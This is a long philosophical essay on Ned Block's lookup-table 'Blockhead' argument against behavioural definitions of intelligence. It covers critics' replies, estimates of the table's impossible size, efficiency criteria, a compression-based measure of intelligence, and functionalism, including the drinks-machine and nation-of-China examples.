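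The list machine would handle the conversation by narrowing down its stock of complete conversations. When the judge opened by asking for an explanation of relativity, it would keep every conversation that began with that request, including some in which the aunt replied that she had never heard of it. It would then choose a reply at random, which would rule out most of these conversations, and the judge's next remark would rule out more.

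Neither version needs grammar, a record of what the aunt believes or any way to work out an answer. If the judge could type only three different remarks, a tree for three turns would need 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies. Block accepts that a tree for real conversation would be far too large to build, but he thinks a definition of intelligence has to hold even for machines that we can only describe.

In an online discussion of whether such a machine could cope with a description of an unfamiliar device, NedBlock (2010) replied that the programmers include in the tree a response to every sequence of letters and spaces that the judge could type. Some of those sequences describe a laser, and others describe a similar device that would break the laws of physics. The programmers respond to each as an intelligent person would.

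The machine can't discuss today's news unless the programmers update it, but neither could an intelligent castaway. It could also match a person's timing. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the programmers would have to store a time for each character along with the reply.

Block thinks that the same method could, in principle, control a robot's entire behaviour. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures at a given resolution is finite, and so is the number of possible series in a given time. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent because of their eyes. So an intelligent being could have a finite number of possible inputs, and programmers could in principle store a response to every possible series.

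### What Block concludes

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, though it can still be good evidence of it. Whether behaviour is intelligent would then depend partly on what produces it.

Strictly speaking, psychologism concerns pairs of systems with exactly the same behaviour, and a machine that always makes sense might not match any real person. Block therefore imagines that the programmers use a complete psychological theory of his aunt to store exactly what she would say.

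Block's argument that nobody unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent was about pretenders who produce their performance by means of beliefs and desires. The machine may look like an unintelligent perfect pretender, but it has no beliefs or desires, so it doesn't pretend in that sense. Block also considers a person with an exceptional memory who learns by heart a brilliant philosophical conversation from strings that philosophers have prepared. If he does this because he wants to look clever, he is already reasoning about how to get what he wants, so he has some intelligence in the basic sense, though he may be less clever than he seems.

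The argument rules out one kind of processing and doesn't require any other, so Block can still count his Martians as intelligent. He suspects the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say exactly what this richness is. He doesn't think he needs to, because we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive even if we had no better one.

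### Whose intelligence the replies show

Block's argument depends on the judgement that the machine isn't intelligent. He supports this judgement partly by claiming that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation, and her colleagues could congratulate her on it.

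The same is not true of every machine, even though people design them all, because designers can give a machine general methods for learning or solving problems without foreseeing what it will do with them. McDermott agrees, though he rejects Block's conclusion. A program can play a game much better than its programmer, and the programmer can't take credit for noticing a forced win that the program may find and the programmer could never have seen, only for the program itself.

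A two-way radio also gives sensible replies if an intelligent person is at the other end, yet we don't credit the radio with intelligence. Behaviourists can easily explain this by saying that the radio has no capacity to respond sensibly, because the person has to hear each question and think of the answer. The programmers of Block's machine never receive any signal from the judge and might have died years earlier, so if anything in the room has the capacity to respond, it is the machine.

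McDermott doubts that recording the replies in advance makes such a difference. He imagines an actor who answers the judge as Aunt Bertha. Then he replaces the actor with a crowd of actors who record a reply to everything the judge might type next, staying one remark ahead. The crowd grows until it is two remarks ahead, then three, and finally records the whole tree of conversations before the judge arrives. At the start the judge is clearly talking to actors, and McDermott can find no point at which a longer delay between recording a reply and using it makes this false. He would therefore disqualify any machine whose replies came from people acting out the conversations.

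Nobody could apply McDermott's rule by looking at behaviour alone, so it doesn't save the behavioural definition. Two machines could give the same reply to every possible series of remarks, even if one played replies recorded by actors and the other worked out its own. To disqualify only the first, we would have to find out where its replies came from.

Block thinks the machine is ultimately unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because its replies are borrowed from its programmers. He says that a machine with the same replies in the same places would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had thought of the puns. The story about the programmers explains why a machine with no intelligence can seem to have so much. It also helps make the example persuasive, and a reader who feels sure about the original machine may feel less sure about the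 accidental one.

### The borrowed chess games

Some critics accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent". They say we normally judge intelligence by what people can do, and that he has added a requirement about internal processes.

Block says that a performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence is a misleading sign of the performer's own. In his example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is certain to win one game and lose the other, or to draw both. Someone watching only one board might take him for a genius, but he found the method in a comic book. Once we know about the method, we stop treating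 the games as evidence of his intelligence, and we don't have to redefine the word "intelligence" to do so.

The story shows that how someone produces a performance can change what we should conclude from it, but it doesn't quite show that intelligence consists in anything more than capacities. A behaviourist can say that Jones would play badly if he had only one opponent, so he never had the capacity to play well.

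Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, describe a chess player who is harder to expose because he owns a chart on which grandmasters have marked the best reply to every legal move at every stage of the game. With the chart he can beat strong players one at a time without being any good at chess himself. A rule change could make the chart useless, but the grandmasters can add replies for every possible change. No test at the board will then expose him, even though he may not know why any of his moves is good. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that our judgement about Block's machine naturally extends what we already think about simple cases like this one.

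Block also appeals to Putnam's account of words for natural kinds, such as "gold" or "water". Fool's gold looks like gold, but a chemist who says it isn't gold has not changed the meaning of the word. Similarly, something might pass our usual tests for intelligence and turn out to be a different kind of thing. This reply is weaker than the chess story. Block thinks Martians could be intelligent even if they process information very differently from us, and he doubts that all intelligent processing belongs to a single kind. If it doesn't, we can't deny that the machine is intelligent merely because its processing is a different kind from ours. We need to know what is wrong with its processing, and Block uses the idea of richness to explain that.

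### What if we turned out to be like that?

Block isn't sure what he would say if psychologists discovered that human beings also produce their replies by searching a stored list. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing goes on in human beings, he would then have to admit that his machine was intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist has to agree that God would then exist, but he can still be an atheist because he doesn't think he is God.

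Block is confident that we aren't like the machine. Readers of his paper can easily think of objections to it, even though nobody stored his sentences and suitable replies in their brains beforehand. Experiments in psychology also count heavily against the idea that we are like the machine.

That settles the factual question, but the critic may have wanted to test how firmly we hold our judgement about the machine. Many people would probably go on calling human beings intelligent whatever psychologists discovered. Block leans the other way in a footnote. He thinks that the meaning of words like "intelligent" includes some minimum requirement. Moses might turn out to have been an Egyptian fig merchant who told tall tales about himself, but he could not turn out to have been a brick. Block would argue that a machine that only searches strings falls below the minimum for intelligence, and anyone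 who disagrees will find his example less convincing.

### Turning an intelligent program into a table

The table need not come from human authors. McDermott supposes that someone has written a program that talks like Aunt Bertha and is as intelligent as she is. It has a store of beliefs, such as the belief that her husband's name is Herb. Each time the judge types something, the program works out a reply and updates the store.

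Programmers often use software that does part of a program's work before the program runs. Here it could create a separate branch for every opening remark the judge might make, work out the program's reply in each, and keep only that reply. It could then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on until it had covered the hour. The program could then run without its beliefs. The belief about Herb, for example, would be replaced by a huge number of branches in which the stored reply was "Herb".

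None of these steps changes what the program would say to anyone. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would lose its intelligence, so he thinks we can't rule out that the final table is intelligent.

This argument challenges Block better than the charge that his machine is only a conduit, because the software works mindlessly and there are no programmers to credit for the puns. But a series of small changes can add up to a large one, just as a child grows up although there is no day on which childhood ends. Each step moves part of the work of finding a reply from the conversation to the time before it, until all of that work is done before the judge types anything.

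Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that the machine lacks the right connection between its earlier and later states. A thinker's later thoughts develop out of earlier ones, whereas the conversation so far determines only which position in the machine's table is active, and has no influence on what that position contains. They reject the explanation that the machine lacks intelligence because someone fixed its replies in advance, since we would still be intelligent if determinism were true and the past had fixed everything we will ever say.

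Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine for his name. A person would form a belief about the judge's name and could combine it with other beliefs, perhaps by wondering whether he was related to another Pradeep. The table machine only moves to a part of the tree where replies that mention Pradeep are already stored. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce, where the duck recipe determines which page the cook turns to but doesn't change what is on it.

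McDermott replies that this differs only in detail from the way any computer moves from one state to the next. Both machines do pass through a series of states, but the original program had one belief about Herb that contributed to many different replies, and it worked those replies out as they came up. Neither is true of the finished table, so the two programs differ in a way that could matter to intelligence, even though they give the same replies.

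### Ben-Yami's objection

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent but denies that its processing is the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. He summarises the argument in an interview with Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*. He says we can tell that the machine is unintelligent without knowing anything about its mechanism, as long as we know that it can only reproduce answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it unintelligent answers, it would have answered unintelligently. It fools the judge because the judge doesn't know this about its linguistic capacities.

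This is partly right. Our judgement doesn't depend on whether the machine uses a tape or a chip, or a list or a tree. Similarly, a teacher who finds out that a pupil copied an essay can withdraw the mark without knowing anything about the pupil's brain.

But "it reproduces answers that people gave it" probably doesn't describe the machine's behaviour. A complete record of what the machine would say in response to every possible series of remarks during the hour would cover all its behaviour in the test. Every reply in that record would be sensible, but the record wouldn't show whether the machine thought of the replies or had them stored.

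The machine would have answered differently if its stored answers had been different, but this does not help either. It concerns what would happen if someone changed the machine, rather than how the machine would respond to a different question. Any of us would answer unintelligently if our brains were changed in the wrong ways.

Ben-Yami could reply that the record starts too late. If it starts when the programmers load the answers, the loading counts as input to the machine, and the machine's behaviour is very different from a person's. The machine stores whatever the programmers supply and later repeats it, whereas an intelligent person given a script full of nonsense would probably notice and might refuse to read it out. An observer could record that difference without looking inside either of them.

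This seems to be the best defence of the objection, and it works against the machine as Block first describes it. It doesn't work against the machine that comes about by accident, especially if its answers can't be replaced. Nobody loads that machine, so there is no earlier behaviour to show that it isn't intelligent. Ben-Yami would have to accept that it is intelligent, decline to judge so remote a case, or deny that it is intelligent because of how it produces its replies.

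He has one more option, because he isn't a traditional behaviourist. He told Marshall that what someone thinks or wants depends on things that are or could become public, and that these include more than behaviour. The origin of a machine's answers could be public in this sense, since anyone could look up who wrote them. He could then call the programmers' machine unintelligent without mentioning its internal processing. But he would be judging it partly by its history, and the definition Block attacked is based only on what a system can do.

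## Whether the lookup-table machine's impossible size matters

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would need far more entries than the universe has atoms. Block thinks this doesn't affect whether intelligence consists in a capacity to behave sensibly. But it could greatly affect what we should conclude about a system that has actually held a long, sensible conversation.

### How large the table would be

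Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, which is a 1 followed by thirty zeros. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. Each sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10^15, so the total is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500.

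The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. If every atom could somehow store a whole conversation, the list would fill 10^1420 universes.

The tree is smaller because it branches only at the judge's fifty or so sentences. That leaves (10^15)^50, or 10^750, branches. A tree with one branch for every atom in the observable universe could allow the judge only about forty remarks at each turn, since 40^50 is roughly 10^80. Block suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, but 850 words can still form far more than forty remarks.

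McDermott gets larger numbers by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. He estimates that the judge then has 3.3 × 10^367 possible remarks at a single turn, even if nearly all the words must come from a list of the 10,000 most common. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is about 10^-35 metres, far smaller than any known particle.

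These numbers count possible conversations, and an intelligent person could take part in just as many. The table is so large because it stores each one separately. Keeping track of which of the 10^1500 conversations is going on would take only about 5,000 bits, since each extra bit doubles the number of cases we can tell apart. McDermott points out that even the current position in his own much larger tree would fit in a few kilobytes. Most of the machine's size comes from the part that selects the next reply given the current position. If the replies followed no pattern, that part would have to be about as big as the table, so a smaller machine has to exploit patterns in what it would be sensible to say.

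### How long a memorised conversation could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the question round and calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. A conversation that carries *b* bits of information has 2^*b* possible versions, so the storage a machine needs doubles with every bit. This gives

*longest test = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ bits of conversation per second.*

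Shieber assumes that English carries 5 bits a word and that people speak 200 words a minute, which makes 16.7 bits a second. For storage he allows one bit in every cubic Planck length of the universe, about 5 × 10^183 bits in all. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, so the table could cover 610 divided by 16.7, or 36.6 seconds, of conversation. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds.

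Even this limit is too high, because the machine can't use storage that is too far away for a signal to arrive before the test ends. Counting only storage within 36.6 light-seconds lowers Shieber's limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

The times in seconds depend on how fast people talk, and people type more slowly, so the results are easier to judge in words. The machine that fills the universe could handle about 122 words, and the one with a radius of a mile could handle about 19.

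### Adding twenty numbers

Conversation is hard to analyse because nobody can say exactly which replies are sensible. Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, therefore considers a task with definite answers. Someone who can't add sits in a room with a book, and people pass her lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to add. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. She uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until she reaches an entry that gives the sum.

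Each of the 20 numbers has 10^10 possible values, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Every atom in the universe would have to hold 10^120 of them. Leaving most of the entries out wouldn't help, because a book with 10^20 entries, which Levesque took to be about the limit of what anyone could store, would have a one in 10^180 chance of containing the answer to a random list.

A pamphlet can do the same job with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Levesque thinks someone who memorised this pamphlet would have learnt to add, even if she had never heard of addition.

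Levesque also imagines a person with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. He counts her as adding if she uses it repeatedly to build a running total and keeps track of the carries. She is then treating each ten-digit number as a single digit in base ten billion. But if her task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, she would just be looking up the answer. So someone can use a large table and still be adding, if she breaks the problem into parts and uses the table again for each part.

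Levesque concludes that any book that could fit in the room would have to contain a method of adding. The method might be unfamiliar but would still be addition, just as the method Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 for multiplying large numbers is still multiplication, though it takes far fewer steps than the one children learn. Levesque is arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. Levesque asks why we should think Chinese is easier to fake than the addition of twenty numbers, if nobody can fake the addition.

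He hasn't proved that every short book that gives the right sums must work by adding. He relies on a judgement about which procedures we would call addition, and that judgement is easier to make for sums than for conversation. He also agrees with Block that if the impossible book did exist, its user would not be adding.

### Why the counterexample need not be buildable

Block's main reply to the objection about size is that a definition of intelligence has to hold even for machines that nobody could build. Defining a grandmother as a woman over fifty with children would be a mistake, even in a village where every such woman happened to have grandchildren. His argument therefore requires only that the machine be logically possible, even if it is physically impossible.

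A behaviourist might say that the link between intelligence and this capacity is a law of psychology rather than a definition. Block answers that physics limits the size of the table, and that physics could be different while human psychology stayed the same. If matter were infinitely divisible, creatures as small as electrons could record the replies, and the whole table might fit into a space the size of a head. People with our psychology could live in that universe too, and the supposed law would be false there.

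Levesque thinks his giant book is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. That is a good answer to anyone who uses Block's machine to doubt a real speaker's intelligence, but it doesn't rescue the definition. The machine's impossibility might also make us wary of our judgement about such a strange case, but we judge the chess player with the grandmasters' chart the same way.

Another objection is that the table works only for a test of limited length. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred. The critic may say that we could go on for ever if we had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, whereas the table would still run out. Block agrees that this is probably true, but the claim requires the critic to distinguish the mechanisms that produce our replies from the ones that interfere with them,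 and a behavioural definition can't refer to either.

Imagining away death isn't enough, because if the human brain cannot erase old memories, it would eventually fill up and we would no longer be able to converse. Someone who became senile at two hundred for this reason could still have been intelligent at fifty.

### Requiring an efficient method

The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. For example, each further sentence multiplies the length of Block's list by 10^15. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had described avoiding this explosion as the task of intelligence.

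Block says that anyone who makes this change accepts his point, because intelligence then depends partly on how a machine produces its replies. A behaviourist could answer that we can measure a machine's size from outside. That makes the requirement easier to check, but size is not part of behaviour, and it matters here only as evidence of the method inside.

Block also thinks "averts" is ambiguous. If it means the method never leads to an explosion, humans may not qualify, because our own methods may merely postpone the explosion until tasks become longer than any we face. If postponing is enough, he thinks a smaller version of his machine might also qualify. It could combine a few trees with tricks like ELIZA's to imitate a bored person who barely listens.

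McDermott doubts that tricks could shrink the table enough. One trick would be to store the judge's name in a labelled slot, so that the machine could use the same branches for a judge named Pradeep as for one named Michio. This saves a lot of space, but the machine now has to retain the name and use it when relevant. McDermott argues that anyone who added enough of these tricks to pass a serious test would be doing research in artificial intelligence, and would no longer have a mere table. He seems right, so Block's worry about human beings is the more serious of the two.

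According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a sceptic about thinking machines would have to claim that every program able to pass the Turing test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, as the table does. The table would then be essentially the best that any programmer could do. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that current mathematics can't prove such a claim. Large language models now make it very hard to believe, because they converse at length without anything like exponential growth in the computing they need. In a note on his essay, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the point that a program that runs efficiently might exist and yet be too hard to find.

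### A machine that computes particles

Block gives another example, meant to satisfy the demand for efficiency. A computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. It calculates how the light from a screen would affect your eyes, how the disturbance would spread through your brain, and how your fingers would move on the keyboard. It then types what you would have typed. Block assumes for simplicity that particles obey Newton's laws.

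A human body contains fewer than 10^29 protons, neutrons and electrons, so a description of them would be enormous but far smaller than 10^1500. A longer conversation wouldn't need a bigger machine, because the computer would keep solving the same equations. Block concedes that the calculation may be impossible in practice, and suggests that a machine could instead simulate a person's nerve cells or psychological processes.

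He thinks such machines are arguably unintelligent. The computer imitates you doing philosophy by calculating the movements of particles, which he takes to be a different activity from doing philosophy. To support this, he imagines a robot that works from a description of your psychology, with a tiny person inside who reads only Chinese. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The person inside consults a manual in Chinese, works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

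Block admits that this argument is incomplete, and the example is much less persuasive than the table. The simulation contains something that corresponds to each of your brain states, and these change one another in the same pattern as your brain states do. Many people would say that if thinking depends on that pattern, the simulation thinks. The tiny person's ignorance also doesn't show that the whole robot is ignorant, since no single nerve cell in your brain has heard of Heraclitus. The table is a strong counterexample to the original definition because it is clearly unintelligent, even though it could never exist. The simulation might be efficient enough for Dennett's definition, but it is a doubtful counterexample because it isn't clearly unintelligent.

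### Measuring the difference between memorising and working out

McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program taking the Turing test should also have to be reasonably small, so that it must compress its information about the world. Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a measure based on a similar idea:

*intelligence density = log₂ N ÷ C.*

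*N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other more briefly. *C* is the length in bits of the system's program and data. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if *C* stays fixed while *N* grows without limit as the problems get larger, so that the density also grows without limit. If the system has to store each new answer, the density falls towards zero, and the system only memorises.

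Take multiplication. There are about 10^(2*n*) pairs of *n*-digit numbers, and the logarithm of that is about 6.6*n*. Each product has up to 2*n* digits and so takes about 6.6*n* bits to store. A table therefore has a density of

6.6*n* ÷ (10^(2*n*) × 6.6*n*) = 1 ÷ 10^(2*n*).

The procedure taught in school needs only the single-digit table, which takes about 700 bits, and rules for carrying, to which Choi allots another 100. Its density is 6.6*n* ÷ 800.

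| Digits in each number | Density of a full table | Density of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 10^-200 | 0.83 |

For single digits the table does slightly better, because the procedure's rules for carrying bring little benefit on such small problems. For longer numbers the procedure does better, and its advantage grows rapidly. Choi also calculates that a version of Block's machine for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary would have a density of about 10^-400.

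The measure has an awkward result for the circuit that adds binary numbers in a computer processor. Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums but doesn't know addition, because its density doesn't rise when it is extended to longer numbers. Each circuit handles numbers up to a fixed length, such as 64 digits, and a circuit for longer numbers needs more parts. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 20 bits to describe the parts for each digit. A 32-digit circuit can add 2^64 pairs of numbers, so its density is 64 ÷ 640, or 0.1. A 64-digit circuit has a density of 128 ÷ 1,280, which is also 0.1. This calculation follows Choi in counting every pair as a separate output, although different pairs can have the same sum. Counting only different sums would lower the densities, but they still wouldn't rise with length.

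This depends on how we measure *C*. We could describe the larger circuit as "64 copies of this part, each passing its carry to the next". Changing 64 to 128 hardly lengthens that description, so the density would grow without limit and the circuits would count as knowing addition. But if we allowed such short descriptions, a multiplication table would also count as knowing multiplication, because "every product of two numbers below 100" is short too. So *C* has to be the length of a full description of the system as built, with every part and entry written out. Choi's measure can then give different scores to two machines with the same outputs, which makes it a form of psychologism.

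Brains, like the adding circuit, are finite. Most people can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody would live long enough to multiply trillion-digit numbers on paper. If a limit on the length of the sums it can do means that the circuit doesn't know addition, it seems that we don't know it either.

Choi replies that paper isn't part of the person. The rules in someone's head stay the same while the partial results accumulate on the page. But the circuit could have paper too. Someone could feed it 64 digits at a time and write down the carries, much as the woman in Levesque's room uses her device. The circuit would still lack a rule that says which digits to take next, where to write the result and when to stop. A person who can add has such a rule, and it would still work if she had more paper and more time. So to say that a finite brain knows addition, we have to describe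 the rule it follows and set aside the limits on its use. Block made the same point about conversations that go on forever.

Levesque's standard is less strict. His pamphlet covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, but he says its user knows how to add, because one more page would extend the method to any list. By that standard the circuit adds too, since more copies of the same part would extend it. This standard seems closer to how we normally judge such cases. Choi's densities also support it, because the circuit's 0.1 is much nearer to the procedure's 0.083 for ten digits than to the table's 10^-20.

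Whichever standard we choose, the measure is better at distinguishing memorising answers from working them out than at distinguishing intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. An 800-bit procedure counts as knowing multiplication under Choi's definition, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Choi also concedes that a truly random source of outputs would technically count as knowing, because the definition doesn't require the outputs to be correct.

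### What a long conversation is evidence of

A room-sized machine that answers hard-to-predict questioners sensibly for an hour can't be looking up complete conversations. Shieber argues more generally that the Turing test can itself reveal the extra conditions that critics say intelligence requires. If Turing claimed only that passing the test is sufficient for thinking in the actual world, a machine that couldn't exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to his claim.

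The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. A real machine could store answers to the million most common remarks, so a judge who uses only those will learn little. The judge would learn more by picking ten nouns at random from a list of 10,000 and asking for a story that includes them in that order. There are about 10^40 such requests, far too many for anyone to have stored a story for each.

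A good story would show that the machine had some way of producing stories it had never stored. It wouldn't show that this process was intelligent, because ruling out a lookup table doesn't rule out every other unintelligent method. It also wouldn't show that intelligence consists in the ability to tell such stories. The conversation is good evidence because we can infer something from it, together with the limits on storage, about the process inside the machine.

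## Functionalism and internal states defined by their role

A long conversation can show that a machine isn't looking up its replies, but it can't show what the machine must be doing instead. Functionalism identifies each internal state by what causes it and what it causes, so it can describe the inside of an intelligent system without requiring a human brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some version of functionalism is still the most widely accepted theory of mental states.

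### The drinks machine

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents), and it has two internal states.

| Coin inserted | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine goes into S2. A second nickel then produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1. If the customer puts in a dime instead of the second nickel, she gets a Coke and five cents change.

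The table defines S1 as the state in which a nickel produces nothing and leads to S2, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves the state unchanged. It defines S2 as the state in which a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel, and either coin leads to S1. It doesn't describe S1 as waiting for ten cents or S2 as waiting for five more, though it is natural to think of them that way. Each definition refers to the coins, the drinks and the other state, not to levers or voltages. Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?* that the machine could even have parts all over the world that communicate by radio.

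The table also specifies what the machine would do with coins that nobody inserts. A machine that has received only dimes fits the table only if a nickel would have sent it into S2. This requirement addresses Searle's worry that almost anything would count as a computer. We could label two features of a wall "0" and "1", label a feature of the wall a moment later "1", and say that the wall has added 0 and 1. Block replies that if the wall had really added, different inputs would have left it in a different condition.

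### From the machine to the mind

Every entry in a machine table has the same form:

*if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it produces output O and goes into state S′.*

A disposition, by contrast, pairs inputs only with outputs. Putnam compared a person's mental states with the states in such a table in 1960, and by 1967 he had come close to identifying the two. Block suggests, as a crude picture, thinking of S1 as a desire for a dime and S2 as a desire for a nickel, though nobody believes that a drinks machine desires anything. Functionalists claim that a vastly more complicated table would describe a person, and each of the person's mental states would be a state in it.

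Block and Fodor criticised this identification in 1972. One difficulty is that a machine is in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs and desires at once, which together produce her behaviour.

The philosopher David Lewis had a more flexible method, which defines all the mental terms together:

1. Write down a theory of how mental states are related to inputs, outputs and one another.
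2. Replace each mental term with a variable, but leave the words for inputs and outputs as they are.
3. Define each mental state as the one that occupies its place in the resulting pattern.

Block's example is a deliberately silly theory. Pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. The method turns this into a definition:

*Someone is in pain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that pin pricks cause x₁, x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, x₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and the person is in x₁.*

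The definition no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry". The same method answers Chisholm and Geach's objection about the ice cream cone, because Lewis can define desires and beliefs at the same time, by the pattern they form together.

The silly theory is too easy to satisfy, because Block could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded cry, and the machine would satisfy the theory but feel nothing. Functionalists have to hope that only things with minds would satisfy a full theory. A full theory of intelligence would be about believing, inferring and planning. Block regards intelligence as a functional kind, like a mousetrap or a gene. Such kinds are defined by what they do, unlike water, which is defined by its molecules.

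### What functionalism keeps and what it adds

Functionalists agree with behaviourists that a system can have mental states whatever it is made of. Identity theorists disagree, because they hold that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our beliefs, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

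Block uses an AND gate to show how little the material matters. An AND gate is a computer part that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Block's version is made of a cat on a leash and three hungry mice. When someone releases two of the mice where the cat can see them, the cat strains hard enough to lift a door, which lets the third mouse reach some cheese. Releasing only one mouse doesn't make the cat pull hard enough. If a fed mouse stands for 1, this does the same job as an electrical gate.

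Functionalism, unlike behaviourism, defines mental states partly by their effects on one another and treats them as real causes of behaviour. Ryle likened mental states to the brittleness of a glass, which he took to be just the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking.

### How the lookup-table machine fares

A drinks machine could also use a lookup table that stores the right output for every possible series of coins. For series of up to ten coins, it would need 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries, while Block's table has four entries and handles a series of any length. Block's machine is in the same state, S1, after one dime as after two nickels, whereas the lookup machine is at a different position in its list in each case, with a separate stored continuation for each.

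A shallow functionalism would consider only inputs and outputs, so it would treat these machines as the same and would have to call Block's conversing machine intelligent. Alter, Howell and Kind present that machine in *Blockhead* as an objection to functionalism, although Block aimed it at behaviourism. It is a good objection to the shallow version. Deeper versions also require the right internal states, and their defenders seem able to reply that the machine lacks them.

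Whether they can depends on what they count as a state. We could group the positions in the list of coin series, calling every position where the customer has no credit "S1" and every position where she has five cents of credit "S2". The lookup machine would then follow Block's four-entry table until its list ran out. In conversation, we could likewise group all the positions at which Aunt Bertha would have been in a certain state of mind and call that group the state. Functionalists who allowed any grouping would have to attribute all her states of mind to the table machine.

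They have a good reason not to allow it. A belief contributes to many different replies, as the belief about Herb did in McDermott's intelligent program. Nothing in the finished table does this. If the program kept that belief as a single record, a programmer could change it to "Frank" once, and every reply that depended on it would change. In the table, she would have to correct each entry separately. A deeper functionalism can exclude the machine on those grounds, but it has to restrict what counts as a state in this way as well as require the right pattern of inputs and outputs.

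### Little men and the nation of China

Block's own objection to functionalism begins with a body that looks like yours but has little men inside its hollow head. Signals from the sense organs switch on lamps in the head, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man carries out one entry in a machine table that describes you. One man's entire job might be to wait until the card reads G and lamp 17 is on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. In a larger version, the billion people of China do these jobs for an hour by two-way radio, and satellites display the card.

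If having the right organisation is enough for having a mind, this nation and its artificial body would have one. Block finds that absurd, but he rejects some easier reasons for denying the system a mind. One is that it would be very slow. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography. Another is Putnam's stipulation that nothing capable of feeling pain can have parts that are separately capable of it, which he made to rule out swarms of bees. In response, Block imagines tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. You settle among them and eat food made of these ships until your body consists of them. Your brain works as before, so it would be strange to say that you had stopped thinking.

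Block's doubt is mainly about experience. If the little men carry out the same psychological processes as you, such as storing and comparing sentences, he accepts that there is good reason to think the system believes and remembers things, but he still doubts that it has sensations. The nation of China example is therefore a much weaker objection to a functionalist account of intelligence than to one of pain.

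The dullness of the little men's jobs isn't a good objection either. Block says psychologists try to explain an intelligent ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. A system that recognises words might have one component that fetches a word, another that compares it with a stored dictionary, and a third that retrieves its meaning. Each of these may have simpler components of its own, down to parts that are completely mechanical. If intelligence can be explained this way, every intelligent system consists of parts that aren't intelligent.

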